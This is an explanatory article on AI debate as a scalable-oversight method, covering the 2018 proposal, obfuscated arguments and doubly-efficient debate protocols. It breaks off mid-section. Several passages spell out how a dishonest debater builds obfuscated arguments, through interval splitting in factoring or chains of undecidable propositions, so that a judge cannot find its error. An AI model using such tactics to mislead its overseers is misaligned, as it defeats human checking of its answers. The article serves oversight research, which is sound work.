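# Doubly-efficient and prover–estimator debate: protocols that limit the computation an honest AI debater needs

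## Debate between AIs and the cost of honest play

AI debate is a proposed way to train and supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a weaker judge, usually a person or a model trained to imitate one, and the judge's verdict is the reward used to train them. Debate is part of scalable oversight, a line of research that tries to keep human supervision accurate when the work is too large or difficult for a person to check in full.

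Researchers hope that in a debate between equally able AIs, the dishonest debater has the harder job. Whether it does depends on how much computation each side needs. The first theory of AI debate, from 2018, let both debaters compute without limit. Actual systems have limits, and in 2020 researchers reported that a dishonest debater could easily build arguments whose flaws an honest opponent could not feasibly find. Later theorists therefore set out to reduce *honest compute*, the computation a debater needs to win while defending the correct answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which one debater writes out a complete argument and the other points to a wrong step in it. Prover–estimator debate followed in 2025. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives its corrected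 form, in which one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the other only assigns probabilities to them.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, described the original debate game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and the judge's instructions can be as loose as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." A model learns the game by self-play. After training, it can answer questions without a debate.

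The debate proposal grew out of the problem of supervising increasingly difficult tasks. For some tasks, a person can show the system what to do. For others, a person can't do the task but can recognise success, as with a robot doing a backflip. In harder cases, an answer has flaws too subtle for the person to notice, but a second system might point them out. Those criticisms may also be mistaken, so someone has to point out their errors too. In a debate, this exchange continues until the judge can settle a point.

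Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The possible points and counterpoints form a large tree, and the debate follows a single path down it, so the judge never hears about the beaches in Bali or the February temperatures in Alaska. If Alice abandons Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. Similarly, the best opening move in Go depends on an enormous tree of continuations, but a novice can watch two strong players finish one game and count the score.

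Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They regarded this as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings. In their experiment on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, two agents competed to convince a classifier that saw only a few pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. These results are encouraging about the judge, but they provide almost no evidence about how much computation an honest debater needs in general. An agent could not lie about the pixel it revealed, and a digit has only 784 pixels to search, so finding a refutation always took little computation.

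### What it means that debate "reaches PSPACE"

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by the resources needed to solve them. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows like some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³, rather than like 2^n. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a short proof, such as a filled-in sudoku grid, that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. It contains all of NP, along with problems such as perfect play in any competitive game of polynomial length.

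Irving and colleagues connected these classes with debate by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time program H that outputs true or false. In the table, q is the question, "∃x" means "there is a statement x", and "∀y" means "for every reply y".

| Form of supervision | When the answer is "yes" | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge answers alone | H(q) | P |
| One agent offers a solution and the judge checks it | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
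| One agent offers a solution and an opponent objects | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| The agents alternate for polynomially many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE |

The bottom row is their theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate of polynomially many turns gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines because every PSPACE problem can be written as such an alternating formula, which is a textbook result. Alice picks the values after each ∃, Bob picks the values after each ∀, and the judge evaluates H at the end.

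Optimal play can take far more computation than judging the debate. Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below some n-bit number. Alice announces the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again says which part is wrong, and after about n rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to do some additions and test whether that number is prime. Alice, however, has to count the primes exactly, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. Bob also has to know the true counts to tell which half is wrong.

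They acknowledge that their model allows the debaters "arbitrary computational power", and they call the complexity classes "analogies only", since no tractable learning algorithm will solve everything in PSPACE. Assuming unlimited computation does little harm in the prime-counting case, because a system that cannot count primes couldn't have answered the question anyway. It does much more harm when the question is easy for both debaters but the pieces of the argument are hard.

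### Completeness and soundness

A protocol works if it has *completeness*, the guarantee that a debater defending a true claim can win, and *soundness*, the guarantee that a debater defending a false claim can be beaten.

In the notation of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, debater A argues for "yes", debater B argues for "no", and a verifier V (the judge) outputs 1 if it accepts A's case. A's expected payoff is the probability that V outputs 1, and B's is one minus that. Completeness c means that when the true answer is "yes", some strategy for A makes V accept with probability at least c, whatever B does. Soundness s means that when the true answer is "no", some strategy for B makes V accept with probability at most s, whatever A does. The protocol is useful when c is well above s.

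Neither those definitions nor the 2018 theorem limits how long the winning strategy takes to run. A strategy for B that exists mathematically but would take longer than the age of the universe to run gives no training signal. The 2023 work therefore bounds the honest strategy's running time, whichever side the honest debater is on, and requires that strategy to achieve the larger expected payoff within the bound.

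### Human judgement as a black box

The program H is an idealization, because nobody can write a person down as a circuit and inspect it, only ask the person questions. Theorists therefore model human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer in a single step. Each query by the judge uses one human judgement, so the number of queries measures how much human labour the supervision needs.

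Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, give the example of a meta-analysis on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher writes a plan in ordinary language: search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, then run the statistics. The plan is a program that takes the literature as input. Deciding whether a study has a "clear" flaw takes human judgement, so that step is an oracle query, and the plan may need one for every study. A language model can predict an expert's answers, but under direct supervision experts would have to check every prediction. Debate is meant to reduce the judge's queries to a few. The debaters may predict human answers as often as they like without adding to the human work.

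Two well-known results in complexity theory show that a weak verifier can check the claims of one powerful prover. IP = PSPACE means that a polynomial-time verifier who can flip coins can check any PSPACE claim by questioning an untrusted prover. The PCP theorem shows that a prover can rewrite a proof so that a verifier needs to read only a constant number of its bits, chosen at random. If these results applied to human judgement, a second debater would be hard to justify.

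The method used to prove IP = PSPACE doesn't work when a formula includes queries to a person. In that proof, the verifier turns a logical formula into a polynomial by replacing "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The polynomial matches the formula when the inputs are 0 and 1, but it also has a value at other points, such as x = 17. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so if the prover lies about the polynomial, a check at one random point will probably expose the lie. But if the formula asks a person whether study number 0 or study number 1 has a clear flaw, there is no study number 17 to ask about. The prover can still do its part of the calculation, but the verifier can't carry out the final check because it would need the person's answer at a point where the question isn't defined.

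A result *relativises* if it remains true when all parties have access to the same oracle. In 1994, Chang and colleagues, and Fortnow, showed that the main theorems about interactive proofs do not relativise. Given a random oracle, with probability one, a single prover and a polynomial-time verifier can no longer handle all of the corresponding PSPACE. The theorem about debate does relativise, because its proof doesn't depend on how H works. The debaters fill in the variables, and the judge evaluates the formula at ordinary inputs, asking a person any question the formula includes for one. Competition between the debaters replaces the algebra used in single-prover proofs. This is a reason to use two debaters when people do the judging, but a weaker one when a program can check every step, because single-prover techniques then become available again.

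### The debates between people at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI called "Reflection-Humans" began testing debate with people in every role. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the aim as getting correct and helpful answers from experts when the evaluators are not experts. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a collection of puzzles that have clear answers and confuse most people, though some experts find them easy. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers did much of the debating themselves, with help from colleagues and contractors.

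Judges recruited through the online platform Positly gave poor verdicts, partly from inattention. The team then accepted only candidates who scored five out of five on a critical-reasoning test and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics condition was meant to screen out people who already knew the subject, because their verdicts couldn't show whether debate helps judges who don't.

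Free-form debates went badly at first because the dishonest debater could dodge questions, or use an ambiguous phrase early and choose its meaning later. The team responded with *recursive debate*, in which each debater stated a set of claims, the opponent could object, and the debate then moved to one disputed claim and repeated the process there. To settle what ambiguous statements meant, the team added cross-examination, in which a debater's fresh copy is questioned without seeing the rest of the debate. When the debaters were human, a teammate stood in for the copy.

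One problem remained after all the repairs. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) named it *obfuscated arguments*. The dishonest debater presents a large argument with a small number of bad steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but not which steps are bad, so the honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being faulty.

Their method for making such an argument requires no special insight into the subject. The debater picks a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues for the subclaim, argues that it implies the answer, and then repeats the process to defend the subclaim. After enough repetitions, the debater is either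 defending something true or has accumulated so many false assumptions that defending the answer is easy.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could do this for every physics question they had been studying. Their evidence is a set of worked examples. They published argument trees for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, in which the early branches don't show which half contains the error. When a reader asked whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, they answered "Not systematically", so it remains unclear how often a fresh expert would have succeeded. Still, the dishonest strategy turned up in ordinary play between people, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues take as a sign that debaters in some settings will drift towards obfuscation.

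### The factoring example

Arithmetic gives the clearest example. Let x be the product of two large secret primes. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that x is composite without finding a factor. Both debaters can run the test, so both know that x has factors. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm that finds them on an ordinary computer, and RSA encryption depends on that difficulty.

A dishonest prover, Alice, claims that x is prime. In fact, x is the product of two primes, exactly one of which is smaller than √x. Alice divides the range from 2 to √x into q intervals and claims of each that it contains no factor of x. Exactly one of the q claims is false. Alice needs almost no computation to write them down, and she doesn't know which one is false. Bob, her honest opponent, must pick one to dispute. If he could reliably pick the false one, he could factor x by repeating the process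 on smaller and smaller intervals.

So he guesses. With probability 1/q he lands on the false claim. If he misses, the claim he has chosen is true, everything Alice says in its defence can be true as well, and he has lost. If he hits, Alice splits that interval into q smaller ones and Bob has to guess again, with the same odds. To catch her he must guess correctly at each of d levels, so his chance is

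(1/q) × (1/q) × … × (1/q) = 1/q^d.

With ten intervals and six levels that is one in a million. For RSA-2048, a public challenge number of 2,048 bits, halving the range each time takes about 1,024 levels to reach a single candidate, and Bob's chance is one in a number with 309 digits. He could give up guessing and check all q^d endpoints, but then the debate has saved no work. A prover who loses one debate in q^d has, from the standpoint of training, a winning strategy. (An estimator avoids the guess by spreading a small probability of error over all the intervals.)

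Factoring became noticeably cheaper in 2026. In September Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260, then the largest RSA number ever cracked, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* Sixteen days later Weis (2026) published the factors of an 896-bit number, found with Anthropic's model Claude, in *RSA-896*. According to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Claude helped adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. In November Kovacs (2026) reported progress against 1,024-bit keys, but none that threatens keys of 2,048 bits or more, in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

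The example therefore still works at the size Barnes and Christiano chose. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on 1 December 2026. Extrapolating from the best classical method, it estimates that the number is about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times harder to factor than the 896-bit record. Given Weis's figure of 30 GPU-years for that record, factoring RSA-2048 would take on the order of a trillion GPU-years, while a test can show that it is composite in a fraction of a second.

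Barnes and Christiano give a version of the trick that uses only logic, without cryptography. Suppose Alice must defend a false statement F. She picks an unrelated proposition A that nobody can settle and that has an even chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is automatically true. Exactly one claim is wrong, and finding out which one requires settling A.

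She then defends "A" with another unsettled proposition B, claiming "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". If A is true, both claims are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. She defends "A implies F" in the same way with a third proposition, C. This gives four claims, one of them false, and each is the false one with probability one quarter. To continue, she needs only a supply of propositions that neither debater can decide. After d levels there are 2^d claims, exactly one of them false, as in the factoring argument with q = 2.

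### Honest arguments that look the same

Barnes and Christiano could not find a way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest arguments that are also very long and depend on every one of their steps. A dishonest opponent can say about such an honest argument what Bob says about Alice's intervals, that there must be a mistake somewhere although nobody can point to it.

In one version of the factoring example, the honest debater claims that a certain test shows RSA-2048 is composite, and offers a proof that the test is correct. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Each then claims that the other's argument contains an error at an unknown place. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost any step in the dishonest one.

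The judge needs a rule for these cases, and both obvious rules fail. If an argument wins whenever the checked step holds up, Alice's intervals win nearly every time, so the protocol isn't sound. If a long argument loses whenever the opponent insists it has a hidden flaw, the protocol isn't complete, because true claims that need long arguments lose. The physics debates show how hard it is to find a workable rule between these two. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest argument trees, and less than half of a tree took about 30 nodes. At the endpoints, the debaters differed by at most a few percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

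A judge can't reliably identify an obfuscated argument by checking whether it reflects how its author came to hold the belief, because an honest expert's argument may not reflect this either. Experts rely on intuitions and shortcuts that a layperson can't check, so they have to build a different, longer argument for the judge. A reader suggested that the honest debater should open a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but that an expert's suspicion may amount to having done many physics problems and feeling that this approach makes things messy. Debate is poor at extracting this kind of knowledge, which comes from patterns in experience.

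This defence might well work for factoring. The judge could learn that factoring is hard and that checking a primality proof is comparatively easy, and so treat a failure to find mistakes in the proof as stronger evidence of correctness than a failure to find them in the list of intervals. Barnes and Christiano therefore did not think factoring itself would defeat debate. They used it as a simple illustration, and were worried about the physics arguments, where the two kinds of argument look much more alike.

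Brown-Cohen and Irving explored a fix in which Bob tests whether Alice can do what she claims. Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice to factor the product. He knows the answer, so he can tell if she is bluffing. This works only if Bob can produce solved examples that Alice can't distinguish from the problems in the debate. He can't do this for certain puzzles built on cryptographic hash functions, because producing even one solved example is as hard as solving the puzzle. A commenter pointed out that Alice could also answer "I don't know" to the test question. Brown-Cohen and Irving's side conceded that they had no useful way to formalise the claim that the test problem and the debate problem are equally hard.

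Random checking works when an argument is small enough for the debaters to go through all of it, or when it can survive a few errors. An argument of the second kind fails only if many steps are wrong, and a random check then soon finds one of them. Barnes and Christiano doubted that most important decisions have arguments of either kind. They concluded that when debaters are restricted to polynomial time, a judge can trust only claims in the class MA, where a prover writes out a complete proof and a polynomial-time verifier with access to random numbers checks it. MA is far smaller than PSPACE, but it still covers arguments much longer than a person would want to read. For those, the opponent has to go through the whole text and point to one wrong line.

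## Doubly-efficient debate when the judge is consistent

A second AI can search a long argument for one wrong line, so that a person only has to look at that line. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* turns this division of labour into protocols with proved limits on the effort of the judge and the honest debater. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, all at Google DeepMind, released the work in November 2023 and published it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2024. Their simplest protocols assume a consistent judge, meaning one who always gives the same answer to the same question. (Human answers that vary need a more elaborate protocol.)

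Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras motivate their work with the example of a language model that drafts laws or contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, and it takes human judgement to decide what a passage means. Having experts read a whole contract to label one training example would be far too expensive. They want a human rater to see only a few sentences, however long the contract is.

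### What the definition requires

A debate protocol consists of three programs: an honest strategy for debater A, an honest strategy for debater B, and the judge's rules V. All three can query the human-judgement oracle. In a *(P, V, q)-debate protocol*, each honest debater runs in time at most P, and the judge runs in time at most V and makes q queries.

The protocol needs completeness above one half and soundness below one half. This means the honest strategy, which the designer fixes in advance, must win more than half the time against any opposing program, even one that runs for exponentially many steps. With a consistent judge and no coin flips, the honest debater wins every time.

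Debate is *doubly efficient* when both the honest debater and the judge work efficiently. The honest debater's time must be polynomial in n, the length of the question. The judge's time must be linear in l, the length of a single query to a person, and at most linear in n. The number of queries must grow more slowly than n, and ideally stay constant. The 2018 definition required only a polynomial-time judge. Under the new definition, the dishonest debater has an advantage it would not have in self-play, where the two debaters are about equally able, so a guarantee that holds under this definition also covers an even match.

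During training, human raters answer the judge's queries. Once the model is in use, the debate runs without them. B looks for a flaw in A's work, and the user relies on A's answer if B reports none. The theorems prove that the honest side has an efficient winning strategy, but not that training will find it.

The two basic protocols start from a program M whose code everyone can see. M would give the right answer if someone ran it in full and asked a person each time it called for a judgement. It can be a set of instructions in ordinary language, such as the plan for the caffeine meta-analysis. M takes T steps and uses S bits of memory. A claims that M outputs 1 on the question x, and B disputes this. Because M is fixed, A can't choose how to break up the problem, whereas Alice could choose to divide the possible factors into intervals.

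The bounds below use O-notation, in which O(T log T) means an amount that grows no faster than a constant multiple of T × log T. Logarithms are to base 2, so log T is the number of times T must be halved to reach 1.

### Halving the computation

The bisection protocol works with *configurations*, each of which is a complete snapshot of the program at one moment: everything in its memory, the place where it is reading, and the instruction it will carry out next. A claims that M gets from the starting configuration to one with output 1 in T steps.

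1. A states the configuration halfway through.
2. B says which half of the computation A has misdescribed.
3. The debate moves to that half and repeats the first two steps there.
4. After about log T rounds, the two remaining configurations are a single step apart. The judge checks that all of A's configurations are well formed and runs that one step, asking a person if the step calls for a judgement.

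(The protocol box printed in the paper swaps the halves at the third step, which would send the debate into the half that B did not accuse. The proof needs the accused half.)

Suppose M outputs 1. A runs M once and states the true middle configuration in every round. Both halves are then always correct, so the last step is correct whichever halves B picks, and A wins.

Suppose M outputs 0. A's opening claim is then false, so at least one half of it must be false, because two correct halves would make a correct whole. B runs M from the start of the disputed stretch to its midpoint and compares the result with what A stated. The first half is false if they differ, and the second half is false if they match, so B can always choose a false half to dispute. B repeats this until only a single false step is left, which the judge rejects.

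The prime-counting debate also relied on halving, but there Bob needed an enormous count to tell which half was wrong. Here B can always find out by running M, which takes at most T steps in the first round, T/2 in the second, T/4 in the third and so on, for a total below 2T.

In Theorem 5.1, each honest debater runs in O(T log T) time, and the judge runs in O(S log T) time and makes a constant number of queries, O(1). The log T factor in the debaters' time comes from tracking where the program is reading, which takes about log T bits. The judge's time comes from reading about log T configurations of S bits each.

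The judge has little work only when the program uses little memory. A configuration of the caffeine meta-analysis would include the text of every study collected so far, and the judge would have to read one configuration per round. The second protocol removes this requirement.

### Pointing to one step

The second protocol relies on cross-examination, the OpenAI team's technique of questioning fresh copies of a debater. Both debaters and the judge can use it here, and the judge may read only selected parts of the debate. To cross-examine a language model, one can run several copies of it, or remove the earlier messages from its context and ask again. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computation, cross-examination extends the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long.

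Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use it for a protocol with three moves. A writes out the transcript, the full step-by-step record of M's computation. B names one entry it says is wrong and the earlier entries that entry depends on. The judge reads only those entries and checks whether the disputed one follows from the others.

If M outputs 1, A writes the true transcript. Every entry follows from the earlier ones, so B has no error to point to, even with unlimited computation. If M outputs 0, any transcript ending in 1 differs from the true one somewhere. B runs M, compares the result with A's transcript line by line, and names the first difference. All the earlier entries are correct, so this one can't follow from them, and the judge rejects it. B should not name a later difference, because a later entry may follow correctly from the first mistake.

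The judge has to hold A to a single transcript. If A could answer the judge's questions one at a time and could see which entry was disputed, it could adjust the neighbouring entries to make that one look right. A fresh copy of A isn't shown which entry is disputed, so it can't tailor its answers this way. The proof also assumes that the judge can tell which earlier entries a step uses, since a dishonest B could otherwise name the wrong ones. One way to ensure this is to write M so that it reads its memory on a fixed schedule.

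Under Theorem 5.3, each honest debater runs in O(T log T) time and the judge in O(l log T) time, again with O(1) queries. These bounds no longer depend on the memory S. The judge reads at most about l bits and needs roughly log T bits to locate each one.

### A computation of a million steps

In a small version of the meta-analysis, the program receives 100 studies, each summarised in 1,000 characters. It sends each summary to a person, who judges whether the study has a clear methodological flaw, and then it runs the statistics. T is 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps. At eight bits per character, each question to the person has l = 8,000 bits and the summaries total S = 800,000 bits. These figures are invented for illustration, and the table ignores constant factors.

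| | Bisection | Cross-examination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest A | Runs the program once and states 20 configurations | Runs the program once and writes 1,048,576 entries |
| Honest B | Runs at most 2,097,150 steps and names a half 20 times | Runs the program once and names one entry |
| Judge's reading | 20 configurations, about 2 million characters | About 1,000 characters, plus some 20 kilobytes of addresses |
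| Human judgements | At most 1 | At most 1 |

Keeping track of positions multiplies the debaters' work by up to 20, so each performs tens of millions of elementary operations, which is trivial for a computer. Software can do nearly all the judge's reading. The person sees at most one summary of 1,000 characters and says whether the study has a clear flaw. Under direct supervision, the person would have had to make 100 such judgements.

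A judge who picked an entry at random would have about one chance in a million of finding a single error. Picking only from the 100 human judgements would raise the chance of finding a wrong one to 1%. B's search is certain to find the error, but it requires running the program once more.

If the program grows from 2²⁰ steps to 2³⁰, the debaters' work grows about 1,500-fold, because there are 1,024 times as many steps and keeping track of positions takes 50% more work per step. The bisection protocol takes 30 rounds instead of 20, and addresses in the transcript take 30 bits instead of 20, but the person still answers at most one question.

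### When the debater has to propose the plan

So far, the debaters have been given a procedure. Difficult tasks may not come with one, and the AI then has to propose it. In Theorem 7.1, A first states a *witness*, which is a proposed solution plus whatever is needed to check it. M is now a program that checks witnesses, and the debaters use the cross-examination protocol to argue about whether M accepts A's witness.

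The theorem covers the class NP with access to the human-judgement oracle, so the polynomial-time check of a witness may include questions to people. When the answer is "no", M rejects every possible witness, so any account of the check that ends in M accepting contains a wrong step for B to find.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras illustrate this with the caffeine question. The researcher now asks the model to write the plan, justify it step by step and carry it out. The plan and its justification are the witness. M consists of two instructions: check that the justification for every step of the plan is clearly correct, then execute the plan. Suppose A's plan counts students' own reports of how much they learned as exam results. B can attack the justification for that step, and a person decides whether it is clearly correct. If the plan is sound but A wrongly discards a study while carrying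 it out, B can attack that step instead.

The resource requirements are the same as for cross-examination. The theorem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the debaters' time as O(T), but its proof in the appendix uses the cross-examination protocol, which takes O(T log T).

The theorem bounds A's time only once A has the witness, and finding a good plan may take far longer than checking it. If the true answer is "yes" but A can't find a good plan, B can win honestly by pointing out what is wrong with the bad plan A offers. B's win then shows that A's plan failed, but not that every plan would.

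### Earlier protocols with competing provers

In 1997, long before anyone proposed AI debate, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian analysed games in which two provers with unlimited computation compete to convince a polynomial-time verifier. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, such games can decide every problem in PSPACE when each prover takes one turn and both move at once. With polynomially many turns, they can decide every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Feige and Kilian relied on the same kind of algebra as the proof of IP = PSPACE, so their protocols don't carry over to a human oracle.

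The bisection protocol has a closer relative in cloud computing. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a computationally weak client that gives the same computation to several servers and can identify the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. The protocol takes logarithmically many rounds and works for any efficiently computable function. It relies on collision-resistant hash functions, which compress data into short fingerprints so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

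The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a working prototype called Quin for Windows programs. In tests on live cloud servers, the protocol was efficient for both the client and the servers. This is good evidence that people can build such protocols for ordinary software, but not that they work when some steps need human judgement. The protocol also assumes that servers can't break the hash function, so it isn't secure against a server with unlimited computation. The 2023 debate protocols don't need that assumption.

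The name comes from *doubly-efficient interactive proofs*, which use one prover. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gives proofs in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier runs in nearly linear time. Such proofs can cover only problems that a polynomial-time verifier could solve alone (Goldreich, 2017, *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*), but they save the verifier time, as doubly-efficient debate does when M is given.

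A second debater makes the verifier's work easier. For a computation using S bits of memory, the best general proof with one prover takes the verifier time roughly proportional to S², and whether this could be reduced to S was an open problem when Goldreich wrote his survey. Bisection achieves S log T and is much simpler. Goldreich also shows that any problem with a doubly-efficient interactive proof must be solvable in almost linear memory, whereas debate with cross-examination works for any polynomial-time program. Most importantly, unlike the earlier single-prover methods, the debate protocols still work when M consults a person. Researchers have since returned to designs with one prover.

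### Why the argument has to be written out

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by restricting what counts as an argument. In the factoring example, if M is the program that tries every factor, Bob can find Alice's error by running M, but for RSA-2048 the number of steps is 309 digits long. If M is a fast primality test, Alice has to write out that test's transcript, which doesn't include her intervals. She also can't offer the intervals as a witness unless a fast program can check them, and nobody knows of one.

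The same restriction excludes honest arguments that are too long to write down. Someone must be able to produce a transcript of polynomial length, and careful people with enough time must be able to check every part of it. The 2018 theorem had no such requirement, because its debaters could argue about exponentially large trees while following only one branch. The restriction also fits Barnes and Christiano's conclusion that a judge can trust polynomial-time debaters only on claims in MA. Theorem 7.1 stays within that limit but reduces the human work from checking the whole proof to checking one step.

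For advanced AI, the excluded cases may include much of what makes the system useful. A model may reach an answer in polynomial time through patterns it learned in training, without any derivation that a person could follow. Or a derivation may exist but be vastly longer than the model's own reasoning. DeepMind's safety team acknowledged this limit in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a 2024 summary of its research. Honest play takes computation polynomial in the length of the argument that a human could judge, but the team wanted it to be efficient in the length of the argument that an AI could judge. The honest debater would have to produce a million pages of argument if a person needed that many to verify what the model can work out in one.

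Honest debaters also have to predict human judgement very accurately. In the worked example, A must predict 100 human answers. If each prediction is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, A gets all 100 right only about 37% of the time. Otherwise, the transcript contains a step on which a real person would disagree, and an opponent who found it would win even if the error didn't affect the conclusion. To have a 95% chance of a flawless transcript, A would need to be right about 99.95% of the time on each question. An opponent who makes the same mistakes might not notice the errors, but the theorem guarantees a win against every opponent. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open whether approximately correct predictions could be enough.

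Even perfect predictions of people's answers don't protect against mistakes in those answers. The protocol defines the right answer as whatever M returns when people answer its questions. If people systematically overlook a statistical flaw, an honest A has to overlook it too, because B could successfully challenge a step that took the flaw into account. The slides for *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* list this kind of bias as future work, along with obfuscated arguments.

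### The objection about perpetual motion

DeepMind's summary started a dispute on the Alignment Forum over whether doubly-efficient debate deals with debate's main difficulties. A commenter, bhauth, argued that it does not, because it still assumes that an AI can express its reasons as arguments and that the judge can follow them. Rohin Shah, one of the team's leaders, replied.

The commenter asked readers of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* to imagine an inventor with a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You know that perpetual motion is impossible, but your boss, who is judging the debate, has never heard of the principle. The inventor plugs something in, the box produces a little electricity, and the boss is impressed. You can't test every possible machine, and if you appeal to a general law, the inventor can point to the sun, which never seems to run out.

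Shah answered that doubly-efficient debate would be about what the boss would conclude after thinking for a long time. You could break the argument into claims: energy is conserved, electricity is a form of energy, and the box has no infinite source of it. The inventor would have to dispute one of these claims or the step from them to the conclusion, and the debate would continue on that point alone. Disputing conservation of energy might lead to claims about how often people have tested it and what they found. Eventually the debate would reach something the boss could check, perhaps the outcome of an experiment. The boss could then pick the right winner without understanding all the physics.

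The commenter doubted that this would work without ideas such as entropy and potential energy, and asked what would happen if nobody could explain "energy" to the judge. Shah accepted that debate at arbitrary scale depends on assuming that no concept remains permanently out of the judge's reach. He didn't expect the gap between judge and debaters to be so wide that the judge couldn't understand their concepts even with unlimited time and explanation. He also wanted to keep the gap fairly small by aligning AI systems in stages. bhauth replied that differences between people are already large enough to cause this problem. Shah answered that disputes between people are far shorter than the explanations he had in mind.

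The theorem can't settle their disagreement on this point. It applies when there is a written argument whose every step the boss could judge, but it doesn't establish whether such an argument exists for the box. Shah's breakdown makes such an argument plausible, but it covers only the top few levels. He also conceded that breaking up the claim this way would probably run into obfuscated arguments. If both debaters know from theory that the box can't work, but neither knows where the inventor went wrong, the honest debater may have no particular error to point to.

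The commenter also asked why anyone would need a debate if an honest strategy were already available. Shah replied that the theorems don't assume the model is honest. They show that answering honestly does better than any other strategy under the rules of the game, which gives a reason to expect training to favour honesty. The argument is therefore not circular, provided that the model can play honestly.

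bhauth's point about unspoken knowledge is harder to answer. A person or a neural network may be right that something is unlikely without being able to explain why, and this sense can be more accurate than any argument they could give. A debater that can use only explicit arguments is therefore weaker than the network that produces them. Shah strongly agreed that this was a problem and said that the theory team was thinking about how to deal with it.

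## Doubly-efficient debate when human judgement varies

Reviewers often disagree about whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. If 75% of them see one, asking a single reviewer could produce either answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* therefore also covers random judgement. For each question, the oracle answers "yes" with a fixed probability, as though the judge had asked a reviewer chosen at random, and a repeated question gets an independent answer. The output of the program M is then random too. M solves a problem if it outputs 1 more than two-thirds of the time when the true answer is "yes", and less than one-third of the time when the true answer is "no".

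B can no longer win just by pointing to a wrong entry in A's transcript, because many different transcripts are legitimate. If A is dishonest, it could write down, for each of the 100 studies in the caffeine meta-analysis, whichever answer suited its conclusion. Some reviewers would have given each of those answers, but the transcript as a whole would look nothing like a typical run of M. In the protocol for random judgement, A instead has to state the probability of each answer, and a coin flip that neither debater controls picks the answer.

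### How small errors change a verdict

A's probabilities also have to be accurate. Suppose M has T steps and A misstates the probability at every step by 1/T. B would need on the order of T² samples to detect the error at any one step, but the T errors together can change the verdict.

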